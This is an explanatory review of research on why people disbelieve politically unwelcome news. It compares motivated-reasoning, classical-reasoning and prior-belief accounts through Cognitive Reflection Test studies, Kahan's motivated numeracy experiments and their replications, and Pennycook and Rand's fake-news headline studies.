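# Motivated reasoning or too little thinking: why people disbelieve news that goes against their politics, and what cognitive reflection tests show

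## What is the dispute, and what would each side expect to see?

Partisan discounting is the tendency to rate news that favours the other political side as less accurate than equally true news that favours one's own. Psychologists, political scientists and economists study it, often by showing people real headlines from social media and asking which are accurate. Researchers broadly agree that people believe politically agreeable headlines more readily than disagreeable ones, but they disagree about why.

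In 2018 Donald Trump admitted that his former lawyer, Michael Cohen, had worked to protect him from accusations of an affair with Stormy Daniels. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, showed American participants a headline based on this event. Suppose a Trump supporter sees a sober headline reporting the admission and marks it inaccurate. The dispute is about why he gets it wrong.

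A Trump supporter who disbelieves an unfavorable headline about Trump may have argued it away. He remembers that the outlet has treated Trump unfairly before, decides that the quotation must be missing its context, and ends up surer of his view than when he started. Or he may have rejected the headline because it felt wrong, without stopping to think. Or he may have judged it unlikely because most of what he had read for two years told him that such stories were invented. A person with no stake in the matter who had read the same things might have agreed.

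The rating is the same in each case, so it cannot reveal the cause. But the effect of more thinking should differ. If the reader argues unwelcome news away, more or better thought should make his mistake more common. If he fails to stop and think, more thought should make it rarer. If he relies on what he already believes, the effect depends on how good those beliefs are. Most experiments in this field rely on that difference.

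### Thinking, and what people want from it

Dual-process theories explain judgement by the interplay of intuition (also called System 1) and deliberation (System 2). Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives an example of each. Recognising your maths teacher as she enters the room takes no effort and does not depend on how clever or alert you are. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes a learned procedure, concentration and motivation, and no answer comes to mind beforehand.

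In most judgements an intuition comes first, and deliberation may or may not follow, since people tend to avoid mental effort. A person who does deliberate can check the intuition and replace it, or find reasons for keeping it. *The Dual Process model* (2025) outlines a revised theory that allows for both, in which several intuitions of different strength compete. When two are close in strength, the reasoner is more likely to override the stronger one. If the override fails, any deliberation goes into justifying the stronger intuition's answer. Intuition can also be right. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023), most people who solve a reasoning problem on a second, unhurried look had already given the right answer on their first, quick try.

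Both sides accept dual-process theory, so it does not settle the dispute. They disagree about how people mostly use deliberation when politics is at stake. That use depends partly on what the reasoner wants. The standard distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

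Both goals work by affecting which beliefs and methods a person brings to a problem. Accuracy goals usually lead people to use more careful methods. In a simulated murder trial that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their verdict were less prone to give too much weight to the evidence they saw first. The expectation helped only if they had it before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they processed the evidence. Directional goals bias the search for beliefs and methods. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall her successes more easily than her failures, and may then build a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She does not notice that her search was one-sided. On Kunda's account, though, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable to them.

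If people can believe what they wish only as far as they can find arguments for it, then people who are good at finding arguments should be able to go further. Dan Kahan, of Yale Law School, defends a view of this kind. Kahan (2013) argues in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* that one person's mistake about climate change has no effect on the climate, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to matter. But a belief that sets the same person against his friends may lose him their trust. People therefore have reason to keep their beliefs in line with those of their group, and motivated reasoning with that goal is called identity-protective cognition. Intuition is enough to pick up the group's position, but people who are good at deliberation can also fend off counterarguments and work out which side a piece of technical evidence helps. Kahan's research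 group calls this "Motivated System 2 Reasoning" in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated System 2 Reasoning (MS2R)*. On this view, people use deliberation to protect their identity, so the best reasoners are the most partisan. Its main support is Kahan's experiments on political evidence.

According to the classical reasoning account, deliberation generally makes beliefs more accurate, whichever side a story favours. On this view, people believe false news because it appeals to their intuitions and they do not bother to check them. Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, not biased* (2019) compared this account with Kahan's view in studies of news headlines.

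The prior-belief account is older than either of them as a rival to motivated reasoning. Kunda opens her review with the objection, made by critics in the 1970s, that people might draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed plausible given what they already believed. For example, suppose that before seeing the headline, the Trump supporter gives the Cohen story a 10 per cent chance of being true and a Clinton supporter gives it 60 per cent. Both think the outlet is four times as likely to print such a story if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, he should now say 31 per cent and she should say 86. They still disagree about whether the headline is accurate, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence and neither has let a wish interfere.

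### The Cognitive Reflection Test

To find out what more thinking does, researchers need to measure how readily a person thinks. Most of the studies in this dispute use Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out what the ball costs.

Ten cents comes to mind at once, and it is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Write *x* for the price of the ball, and the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 5 cents. The other two problems set the same kind of trap. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? (Five minutes, though 100 is tempting.) If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half the lake?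 (Day 47, though 24 is tempting.)

Frederick had evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Respondents often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 next to it, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer. People also do far better on similar problems with no tempting wrong answer, such as one in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

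Each correct answer earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 3. Among Frederick's 3,428 respondents, most of them university students, the mean was 1.24. A third of them scored 0 and 17 per cent scored 3. Students at MIT averaged 2.18, and students at the University of Toledo 0.57. In Kahan's sample of 1,750 American adults the mean was lower, at 0.65, and only 13 per cent solved the bat-and-ball problem. The test cannot distinguish among the many people who score 0. Pennycook and Rand used a longer one, with the original three problems reworded and four more that need no arithmetic. Researchers also disagree about whether a high score shows ability or a willingness to make the effort.

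### The headline task

Participants also judge the accuracy of news headlines. In their first study, Pennycook and Rand used 15 false headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and 15 true ones from mainstream outlets such as NPR and *The Washington Post*. Five of each favoured Democrats, five favoured Republicans and five had no political content. One false headline favouring Democrats read "Pennsylvania Federal Court Grants Legal Authority to REMOVE TRUMP After Russian Meddling". One favouring Republicans was about Hillary Clinton being drunk on election night. Each headline appeared as it would on Facebook, with a picture, byline and source, and participants rated its accuracy on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". In other versions of the task, they answer yes or no.

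Before the main study, Pennycook and Rand asked 195 other people to assume that each political headline was true and say whom it would favour, from 1 (Democrats) to 5 (Republicans). The Democratic headlines averaged about 2.3 and the Republican ones 3.7, so the two sets leaned about equally far from the midpoint. They could still differ in other ways. For example, one party's false headlines may be less plausible than the other's. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) used headlines from the same kind of pretest and note that they balanced them only on partisanship.

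Whether a headline is concordant or discordant depends on the reader. Pennycook and Rand asked participants whom they would choose if they had to pick between Clinton and Trump, and classified the headlines for each participant accordingly. The court story is concordant for a Clinton supporter and discordant for a Trump supporter. Because the sample included both, each political headline was concordant for some participants and discordant for others.

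The ratings yield two measures that are easy to confuse. Truth discernment is a reader's average belief in true headlines minus their average belief in false ones. Someone who gives true headlines 2.9 on average and false ones 1.8 has a discernment of 1.1. Partisan discounting compares belief in concordant and discordant news. A reader can be good at telling true headlines from false ones and still give all discordant news lower ratings.

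### What each account predicts

The table shows how belief in each kind of headline should change as reflection scores rise. The entries for the motivated System 2 and classical accounts follow *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), whose predictions are about the answers people give with more or less deliberation. Applying these predictions to test scores also assumes that high scorers deliberate more, or more effectively, when they read the news.

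| Kind of headline | Motivated System 2 account | Classical account | Prior-belief account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant, true | More belief | Same or more belief | No fixed prediction |
| Concordant, false | More belief | Less belief | No fixed prediction |
| Discordant, true | Less belief | Same or more belief | No fixed prediction |
| Discordant, false | Less belief | Less belief | No fixed prediction |

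The motivated System 2 and classical accounts make clearly opposing predictions only in the middle two rows. Both predict that high scorers will reject more discordant falsehoods, so that result would not favor either account. For false news, the most important test is the concordant falsehood. Kahan's view implies that good reasoners will convince themselves the story is true, while the classical view implies that they will recognize it as false. True discordant headlines, such as the one about Cohen, are just as informative.

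The last column has no predictions because they would depend on what each reader already believed, which a researcher would have to measure first. In their 2021 review, *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand suggest that people who reason well may give more weight to what they already believe about the facts. Reflection should then improve judgement where those beliefs are sound, but it may not where partisan media or politicians have distorted them. They give climate change as an example of such distortion.

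The table can also be read by comparing the gap between belief in concordant and discordant falsehoods, which can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose that 40 per cent of low scorers believe concordant falsehoods and 30 per cent of high scorers do, while belief in discordant falsehoods drops from 30 per cent to 10. Belief in both kinds falls as scores rise, as the classical account requires. But the gap between them doubles from 10 points to 20, so the better reasoners are also more partisan. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a 2023 registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect the data), therefore treats the effect of reflection on the partisan gap as a separate question.

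### Two claims under one name

The table has no column for motivated reasoning in general because the general claim does not imply any particular effect of more thinking. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) observe in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that researchers now mostly use the term for cases in which a directional goal outweighs the goal of accuracy. This definition leaves open how people reach the conclusion they want. They may build clever arguments for it, or they may accept welcome news quickly and scrutinize only unwelcome news. In the second case, a reader believes a false story that suits his politics because he thought too little about it, and he thought too little because he wanted it to be true. More reflection might then correct the belief, as the classical account predicts, even though his reasoning was motivated.

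Kahan distinguishes motivated reasoning from motivated System 2 reasoning. One view he argues against is that motivated reasoning comes from intuition and people deliberate too seldom to correct it. Someone who holds that view can consistently believe in motivated reasoning and reject motivated System 2 reasoning.

The labels in the literature make this easy to miss. Pennycook and Rand call the motivated System 2 account "one form" of the motivated reasoning account, and Bago and colleagues add in a footnote that other forms may make different predictions about deliberation. But the full title of *Lazy, not biased* contrasts a lack of reasoning with "motivated reasoning" without qualification. The paper does make a separate comparison that bears on the broad claim, but its correlations with reflection scores mainly test the narrower System 2 account. Martel and colleagues go further and use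 the name "motivated cognition account" for the view that analytic thinking is chiefly to blame for belief in false news. If high scorers reject false news that favors their own side, that is strong evidence against the idea that deliberation serves identity, but it leaves open whether low scorers believed such news because they wanted it to be true.

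## Do better reasoners read political evidence in a more partisan way?

Kahan's main evidence that the best reasoners are the most partisan comes from experiments that did not use news headlines. In one, participants judged whether a psychological test was any good, and in another they read a small table of numbers. Other researchers have repeated the second experiment in several countries, and most have not replicated his result.

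### Why skill might serve the group

In Kahan's theory, people unconsciously fit their beliefs to their group's because they have more to lose from falling out with friends than from being wrong about the climate. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this expressive rationality, because people benefit from what they show others by holding the belief.

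When everyone has this habit and each side defends its own facts, a democracy takes longer to agree on what the evidence shows and to act on it. But no one can improve matters by changing only their own mind, and they may lose friends if they try. Kahan calls this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which every herder has reason to overgraze a shared pasture.

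The theory applies to only a few questions. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections or whether radiation from mobile phones is dangerous. On questions like these, Kahan and his co-authors expect people who understand science better to reach better conclusions. The incentive changes only when a position on a factual question becomes a sign of group membership, as positions on climate change and gun control have.

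On questions where people's answers signal which group they belong to, Kahan expects skilled reasoners to be the most partisan, because they are better at seeing which side the evidence helps and at resisting evidence against their own side. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), Kahan extends the theory to false claims. He says people more readily accept false claims that suit their group, and less readily give them up.

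The first support came in 2012, when Kahan and several colleagues reported that the Americans with the most scientific knowledge and the best number skills were also the most divided over the risks of climate change, as the Cultural Cognition Project recounts. But such people may differ from others in many ways, such as how much they read about politics, so this correlation could not show that they had used their skill to defend a side.

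### Judging a test that flatters one side

Kahan designed his 2013 experiment to test this directly. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,750 American adults, a sample meant to match the national population, and they took the three-question CRT. They then rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is.

All of them had just taken the same test, and Kahan had divided them into three groups. He told one group only that psychologists believe the test measures these qualities. A second group also read that, in a recent study, people who accept the evidence for climate change had scored higher than people who reject it, and that this would imply they are more open-minded. The third group read the same thing with the two sides reversed.

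When Kahan did not mention climate change, participants on the left and right both rated the test 3.0 on average. When told that believers in climate change did better on it, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. When told that sceptics did better, the right rated it 3.1 and the left 2.6.

The two sides shifted by similar amounts, 0.86 of a point for the left and 0.75 for the right. This counts against the view, which Kahan was also testing, that conservatives are especially prone to motivated reasoning. Guay and Johnston (2022) also found little evidence for that view, according to a re-examination of their study by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues. The two sides also had similar CRT scores. Liberals averaged 0.75 correct answers and conservatives 0.67, a difference that chance could easily produce, while Republicans did slightly better than Democrats.

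Kahan then asked whether the split was wider among people who had done well on the test. He compared people with no correct answers, about 60 per cent of the sample, with people who had two correct answers. Only a fifth of the sample scored two or more. Among participants who had read that climate sceptics score higher, low-scoring liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to call the test valid. High scorers disagreed by party, and the gap between them was 28 percentage points (±19) wider than the gap between low scorers. Among participants who had read that believers score higher, both low and high scorers split by party. The gap was 8 points (±11) wider among high scorers, so it may not have been wider.

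Polarization therefore grew with reflection in only one of the two conditions in which Kahan expected it to. After seeing the results, he suggested that low scorers may have missed the point of the dense text when that point was unfamiliar, since people often hear climate sceptics called closed-minded but seldom hear it said of believers. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case that reflection makes people partisan. If he is right, low scorers were even-handed in one condition because they had not understood which side was being called closed-minded, and reflection made no clear difference in the condition that everybody understood.

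The statistical evidence is also weaker than Kahan reports. He gives a *p*-value of 0.01 for the overall improvement from adding reflection to his model, but his test statistic, 12.64 on six degrees of freedom, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The one interaction he emphasises has stronger support, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

Another problem is that the question has no agreed answer. Suppose a liberal believes, for good reasons, that climate sceptics resist evidence. If he then hears that sceptics excel on a test of open-mindedness, he has some reason to doubt the test, and it would be hard to show that he reasoned badly. Kahan himself writes in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated system 2 reasoning* that he does not think the CRT measures open-mindedness.

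### A table with a right answer

For their next experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave a problem with a correct answer to 1,111 American adults, again recruited by YouGov. In the neutral version, researchers have tested a new cream for skin rashes by giving it to one group of patients and not to another.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
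| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The question is whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 improved, which is 75 per cent. Of the 128 who did not, 107 improved, which is 84 per cent, so patients did better without it. A reader who focuses on the largest number in the table, the 223 users who improved, could wrongly conclude that the cream works. More users got better than got worse, 223 against 75, but that comparison ignores the untreated patients, who may have recovered just as often. More users than non-users got better, 223 against 107, but that comparison ignores the sizes of the groups.

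Like the CRT, the problem requires a person to distrust an attractive first answer and do some work. Kahan and colleagues measured the ability to do this work with a nine-question numeracy test that included the three CRT problems. Participants scored 3.7 on average.

For the political version, the researchers kept the same numbers but changed the labels. The rows now stood for cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns for cities where crime had gone down and cities where it had gone up. With the headings in this order, the table seems at a glance to show that bans reduce crime, but the proportions support the opposite conclusion. In both versions, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. Each participant saw one of the four resulting tables.

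Suppose that a liberal and a conservative, both good with numbers, look at the table that seems at first glance to show that bans reduce crime. The liberal likes that answer and stops. The conservative dislikes it, so he compares the proportions and finds that the data support his side. A conservative who is bad with numbers may dislike the answer just as much, but he is less likely to discover this. If people use their skill selectively like this, the two parties should disagree most among people who are good with numbers.

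Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. On the skin-cream tables, numeracy helped liberals and conservatives equally. Among people in the top tenth for numeracy, three quarters answered correctly on the skin-cream tables, but only 57 per cent did on the gun tables.

The researchers used a statistical model to compare the parties among people with three correct answers on the numeracy test and among people with seven. In the less numerate group, people whose politics agreed with the correct reading of the data were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics conflicted with it. In the more numerate group, the difference was 45 points. Partisans did not differ in this way on the skin-cream tables.

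Nearly all of the widening came from people whose side the data favoured. When the data showed that crime had risen after a ban, highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to recognize this. When the data showed that crime had fallen, highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to recognize it. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the difference was 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, neither distinguishable from zero. Highly numerate people were no less accurate than others on any table. They were more polarized because their skill seemed to help them only when the answer suited them.

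Kahan and colleagues could also reject a simpler explanation, that people ignored the numbers and chose their party's answer. If people had done that, less numerate partisans would have done as well as highly numerate ones whenever the correct answer fit their party's position, but the less numerate did much worse.

Kahan's theory depends on the partisan gap growing with numeracy, but the experiment measured that growth imprecisely. The gap was 20 points wider among the more numerate, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could be as small as 4 or as large as 36. If the four tables were equally common, only about 55 of the people who saw a gun table were in the top tenth for numeracy. Unexpectedly, people were also about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed crime rising after a ban, whatever their politics. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people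 on both sides expected a ban to fail. Such expectations can affect how people read a table even if they have no party loyalty, and critics have since argued that prior beliefs, not identity, could explain the main result.

### Replications and the argument about samples

Researchers disagree about how often this experiment has replicated, partly because "motivated numeracy" can refer to two results. The first is that people read a table more accurately when the correct answer suits their politics, a concordance effect like the one in headline studies. The second is that this advantage is larger among more numerate people. Only the second result supports the claim that people use their reasoning skill to defend their political identity.

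*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four successful replications of the original finding. Kahan and Peters replicated it themselves with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka found it among both liberals and conservatives, on issues that included health care and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood found it in three studies of gun regulation, and Nurse and Grant found it among 504 Australians with a problem about climate change.

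Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand list the replications differently in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They cite the Australian study as the one success by an independent team, alongside six failures and three mixed results. One of the six failures is the study by Connor and colleagues, who had described their result as a reproduction of the effect. Connor's team asked 746 people, most of them British, to read a table about whether a strict immigration policy reduced radicalization. They reported motivated numeracy but found no evidence that highly numerate people were more polarized than others. That counts as a failure if the effect is defined as polarization that increases with numeracy.

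Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, reported the earliest published failure to replicate Kahan's effect, which led to an open dispute. They found that people in general showed motivated reasoning, but not that numerate people showed more of it. Their participants were 66 students, of whom about 1 per cent were conservative, as Brandt points out in *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*. Ballarini and Sloman tried to make up for the small sample by giving each student several problems. Brandt explains that this could not work because repeated problems help researchers compare one problem with another, while comparing more and less numerate people, or conservatives and liberals, requires a larger and more varied sample.

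Kahan objected in emails that a blog later published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). Ballarini agreed that "replication" had been the wrong word and that the differences between the two studies probably explained her null result. Sloman at first made a similar concession but then stood by the paper. He wrote that he and Ballarini had expected to see Kahan's pattern but had found the opposite, and that sample size did not explain why the effects they did find were so systematic. Kahan and Peters also replied in a paper presenting their successful repetition. They blamed the lack of statistical power in Ballarini and Sloman's study, according to the abstract on the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* page.

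This is a good reply to a study of 66 students. Measuring how much a gap grows with skill is harder than measuring the gap itself, because a researcher has to estimate the gap at several levels of skill, and the errors add up. A small study can easily miss real growth. A sample with hardly any conservatives, or hardly anyone who struggles with numbers, also cannot show how those people differ from the rest.

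The reply is harder to apply to some later studies. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and gave the original problem to 3,000 people. They found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, although Stagnaro and colleagues class their result as mixed. In Sweden, Thérese Lind and colleagues asked people to interpret figures about refugee intake. Linköping University (2019) reported that people misread the figures to fit their world view, but that those with better number skills did so less. Two more of the failures on Stagnaro's list concerned COVID-19.

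None of these studies settled whether their samples hid the effect. People who take paid surveys online may be unusual in ways that would hide it. Connor's team recruited such people and ran out of money before reaching the 1,600 they had planned for. Kahan had argued earlier that a test needs a large sample that resembles the American public.

### A probability sample

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to meet that demand by using AmeriSpeak, a panel run by the research organisation NORC that selects people at random from a national sampling frame instead of waiting for volunteers. Before starting, they checked with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough to answer the earlier criticism. They also registered their plan in advance. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study.

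Each participant considered one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. Participants first gave their position, then took a nine-question numeracy test, then read about a study that compared cities with and without a policy. The table used the numbers from the original experiment, and the researchers randomly varied which answer was correct. If identity affects how people read such tables, asking for their position first should, if anything, have made the effect more likely to show.

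Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer agreed with their politics. This advantage did not depend on numeracy (interaction = 0.002, *p* = 0.94). Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount when the correct answer agreed with participants' politics (a coefficient of 0.111) and when it did not (0.110). In the original experiment, the effect of numeracy was close to zero when the correct answer did not agree with participants' politics.

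Some of the printed confidence intervals are wrong. For example, the interval for the overall effect of numeracy runs from 0.035 to 0.077, which excludes the estimate of 0.111. These errors make it hard to say exactly how large an interaction the study could have missed. Still, the two nearly identical coefficients are hard to reconcile with the pattern that Kahan and colleagues reported.

Averaging over five subjects might have hidden an effect that exists only for guns, so Stagnaro and colleagues also looked at gun control separately. On that subject, the more numerate people showed less bias. People in the lower half for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while for people in the upper half the advantage was 2 points and could have been zero. The difference between the halves was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089), so it does not establish that numeracy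 reduces bias. Taxation was the only subject on which the gap seemed to grow with numeracy, as Kahan would expect, but that result was not significant either (*p* = 0.069). The gap also did not appear to grow with numeracy among liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans taken separately.

Stagnaro and colleagues also asked whether people did better with politically welcome answers only because those answers matched their existing beliefs about the policy. When they adjusted for those beliefs, the advantage fell only slightly, to 8.1 points. They concluded that their results support some kind of motivated processing but cast doubt on the version in which analytical skill makes it worse.

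### After the probability sample

In 2021, Yu and Opfer gave the gun and skin-cream problems to 1,000 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They reported the results in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024). Once again, the partisan gap did not reliably grow with numeracy. On one of the two gun tables, where the correct answer was that crime had risen, numeracy helped liberals significantly more than conservatives. This was the opposite of Kahan's prediction, because the answer suited conservatives.

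Yu and Opfer then replaced party and ideology with a more direct measure of what people believed. Before showing anyone a table, they had asked whether gun control, or a new skin cream, was likely to make things better or worse. With this measure, the advantage of an answer that fit people's beliefs did increase with numeracy, for the skin cream as well as for guns. Political groups have no position on an imaginary skin cream, so Yu and Opfer attribute the pattern mainly to prior beliefs.

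The study's data are odd in other ways, however. More numerate people did worse on two of the four tables, including one about the skin cream, whereas in the original study numeracy had helped on both skin-cream tables. Participants were also less accurate overall when the data agreed with their earlier opinion, which neither Kahan's theory nor an ordinary prior-belief account predicts. The sample was 53 per cent Democrats and only 21 per cent Republicans. These problems make the study a weak test of both Kahan's theory and its rival.

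In the same study, Yu and Opfer showed half of the participants the numbers as shaded lengths on two lines instead of in a table, so that the proportions were visible. Accuracy rose from 43 to 56 per cent. The lines helped about as much with the skin cream as with guns, which suggests that many of the mistakes in these experiments come from trouble with proportions rather than from politics.

Scholars still describe the question as open. In 2024 a philosophical critique of Kahan's proposed mechanism, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, called the science "hardly settled" and observed that the results do not seem to replicate easily. That is a fair description of the finding that partisan bias grows with numeracy, which rests mainly on the original study, a repetition by the same researchers and the Australian study. The best-designed independent test found no such increase.

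The concordance effect has replicated much more consistently than the finding that skill strengthens it. Ballarini and Sloman found general motivated reasoning among their students, Lind's team found it in Sweden, and Stagnaro's team found it in a national sample of Americans. Kahan's argument about incentives could therefore still explain why people favour their own side, even if he was wrong that skill makes them do it more. In the national sample, numerate people read unwelcome tables more accurately than less numerate people did but, like everyone else, they did about nine points better with welcome tables than with unwelcome ones.

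## Do people with higher reflection scores judge news better, whichever side it favours?

People given Kahan's gun problem could work out the correct answer from four numbers, but people reading a headline have nothing to calculate and must decide whether the story sounds true. Pennycook and Rand thought false headlines were a strong test of Kahan's theory because such stories are very partisan and plainly untrue.

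### Two studies with headlines

In January 2017, 802 Mechanical Turk workers rated the 30 headlines and then took the seven-question CRT. Of these workers, 483 preferred Clinton and 317 preferred Trump. That summer another 2,644 workers did the same with 24 headlines, all political. They were the control groups from five experiments on fact-checking, and more than half had been invited because they had earlier described themselves as conservatives. This made the split more even, with 56 per cent preferring Clinton. Thirteen of the 24 headlines had already appeared in the first study, so the second is better evidence that the result holds for other people than that it holds for other headlines.

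The table gives the correlations between CRT scores and accuracy ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that people with higher scores tended to rate the headlines as less accurate.

| Kind of headline | Clinton supporters, Study 1 | Clinton supporters, Study 2 | Trump supporters, Study 1 | Trump supporters, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant, false | −.25 | −.20 | −.08 | −.14 |
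| Discordant, false | −.16 | −.21 | −.12 | −.17 |
| Concordant, true | .13 | .08 | .16 | .04 |
| Discordant, true | −.03 | .04 | .15 | −.01 |

Kahan's theory predicts positive numbers in the top row, and all four are negative. The weakest, −.08 for Trump supporters in Study 1, could easily be zero, but nothing suggests that reflective people are more likely to believe false stories that suit them. Clinton supporters with high scores were more sceptical of stories like the one about a court removing Trump than those with low scores were.

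His theory also predicts negative correlations in the bottom row, where the evidence is less clear. In Study 1, more reflective Trump supporters were more likely to believe true news that helped Democrats, but in Study 2 there was no such link. The correlations for true headlines are all small, and only one of the four in Study 2 differs reliably from zero. Reflective people judged news better mainly because they rejected more false headlines.

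Pennycook and Rand found that people with higher CRT scores had better truth discernment, with correlations of .27 in Study 1 and .22 in Study 2. Adjusting for age, gender, education and conservatism lowered these only slightly, to .22 and .19. The correlation was positive in both political camps and for headlines favouring either party, but its size ranged from .10 to .28. At .27, CRT scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in discernment between people, so they are a poor guide to how well any one reader judges news. That correlation is still fairly large by the usual standards of research on individual differences.

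In Study 1, Pennycook and Rand checked whether reflective people did better because they follow the news more closely and had already seen the headlines. They dropped every headline that a participant recalled seeing, and the correlation between reflection scores and discernment stayed at .24. This check does not rule out that reflective people know more about politics, which could help them judge stories they have never seen.

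High scorers were also less willing to share false headlines on social media, but in Study 2 they were less willing to share true ones too. Among Trump supporters, the correlation between reflection and willingness to share Republican headlines was −.17 for both true and false headlines, so reflection had no link with preferring to share true ones. These answers may differ from what people do online, because participants had just rated each headline's accuracy, which could have made them more careful about sharing it.

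### Better judgement of friendly news

In both studies, participants told true headlines from false ones better when the headlines favoured their own side, by 0.32 standard deviations in Study 1 and 0.18 in Study 2. Pennycook and Rand took this as evidence against motivated reasoning in general, not just Kahan's version of it, because motivated readers should be easiest to fool with stories they like.

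A reader can be better at telling true from false headlines when they favour his own side and still be biased towards that side. For example, he could rate his own side's true headlines 3.0 and its false ones 2.0, and the other side's 2.5 and 1.7. His discernment, the gap between his ratings of true and false headlines, is larger for his own side (1.0 against 0.8), yet he also believes his own side's headlines more whether they are true or false. Discernment doesn't measure that bias, which is why later researchers turned to signal-detection measures, which score accuracy and partisan leaning separately.

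Trump supporters were somewhat worse at discernment overall. In Study 1 they did worse than Clinton supporters on Democratic headlines and on headlines with no political content, while in Study 2 each group was better at judging its own party's headlines. Conservatism was associated with lower discernment even after the researchers adjusted for reflection. Some of this could come from the researchers' choice of headlines, since one party's false stories may have been easier to spot. That would not explain the gap on non-political headlines, which was modest (0.24 standard deviations).

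Pennycook and Rand made their raw data public, which let others reanalyse each person's results using d′, the signal-detection measure of how well someone tells true from false. The reanalysis confirmed that discernment rises with reflection. On average, even people with the lowest CRT scores did better than chance, including on news that went against their politics. The original scores could not show this because they measured each person only against the sample average.

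The reanalysis of Study 1 also suggested that reflection made more difference when the news favoured the reader's own side. People with low scores judged both sides' headlines about equally well, while people with high scores were noticeably better at judging their own side's headlines. In the original correlations, this pattern appears among Clinton supporters, whose reflection scores correlated .28 with discernment on Democratic headlines and only .10 on Republican ones. Among Trump supporters, the two correlations were about the same, at .20 for Republican headlines and .23 for Democratic ones.

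The reanalysis also found that most participants had marked at least some of the false headlines as accurate, although their average ratings of these headlines were low. This answers Kahan's suggestion that the data really show that nobody falls for fake news.

### Plausible headlines and partisan headlines

Reflective people might reject false headlines because they notice that the stories are far-fetched. To test this, Pennycook and Rand compared headlines instead of people. For each political headline, they calculated the correlation between CRT scores and accuracy ratings, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters. A negative correlation means that reflective people believed the headline less than others did. Pennycook and Rand then tested which features of a headline predicted this correlation, using the pretest ratings of its partisanship and of how likely it was to be true.

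A headline's plausibility predicted very well how reflection was related to belief in it, with a correlation of .80 among Clinton supporters and .82 among Trump supporters. Reflective people believed headlines that seemed unlikely less than others did, and tended to believe those that seemed likely more. A headline's partisanship predicted this relationship poorly, with correlations of −.16 and −.17, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that people use reflection to judge whether a story is plausible, whichever side it favours.

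However, each camp supplied its own plausibility ratings, so plausibility, the stronger predictor, already includes any effect of partisanship on what people find likely. For example, Trump supporters in the pretest might rate a headline 5 out of 7 for likelihood while Clinton supporters rate it 3. If the pattern holds, belief in the headline will rise with reflection among Trump supporters and fall with it among Clinton supporters. Reflection would then push the camps apart, as Kahan would expect, but the analysis would count this as an effect of plausibility.

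This matters more for the claim that partisanship plays little part than for the false headlines, since people with higher reflection scores believed nearly all of those less. The analysis compares plausibility, which may include partisan belief, with a rating of which party a story helps, so it could not have shown how much plausibility depends on that.

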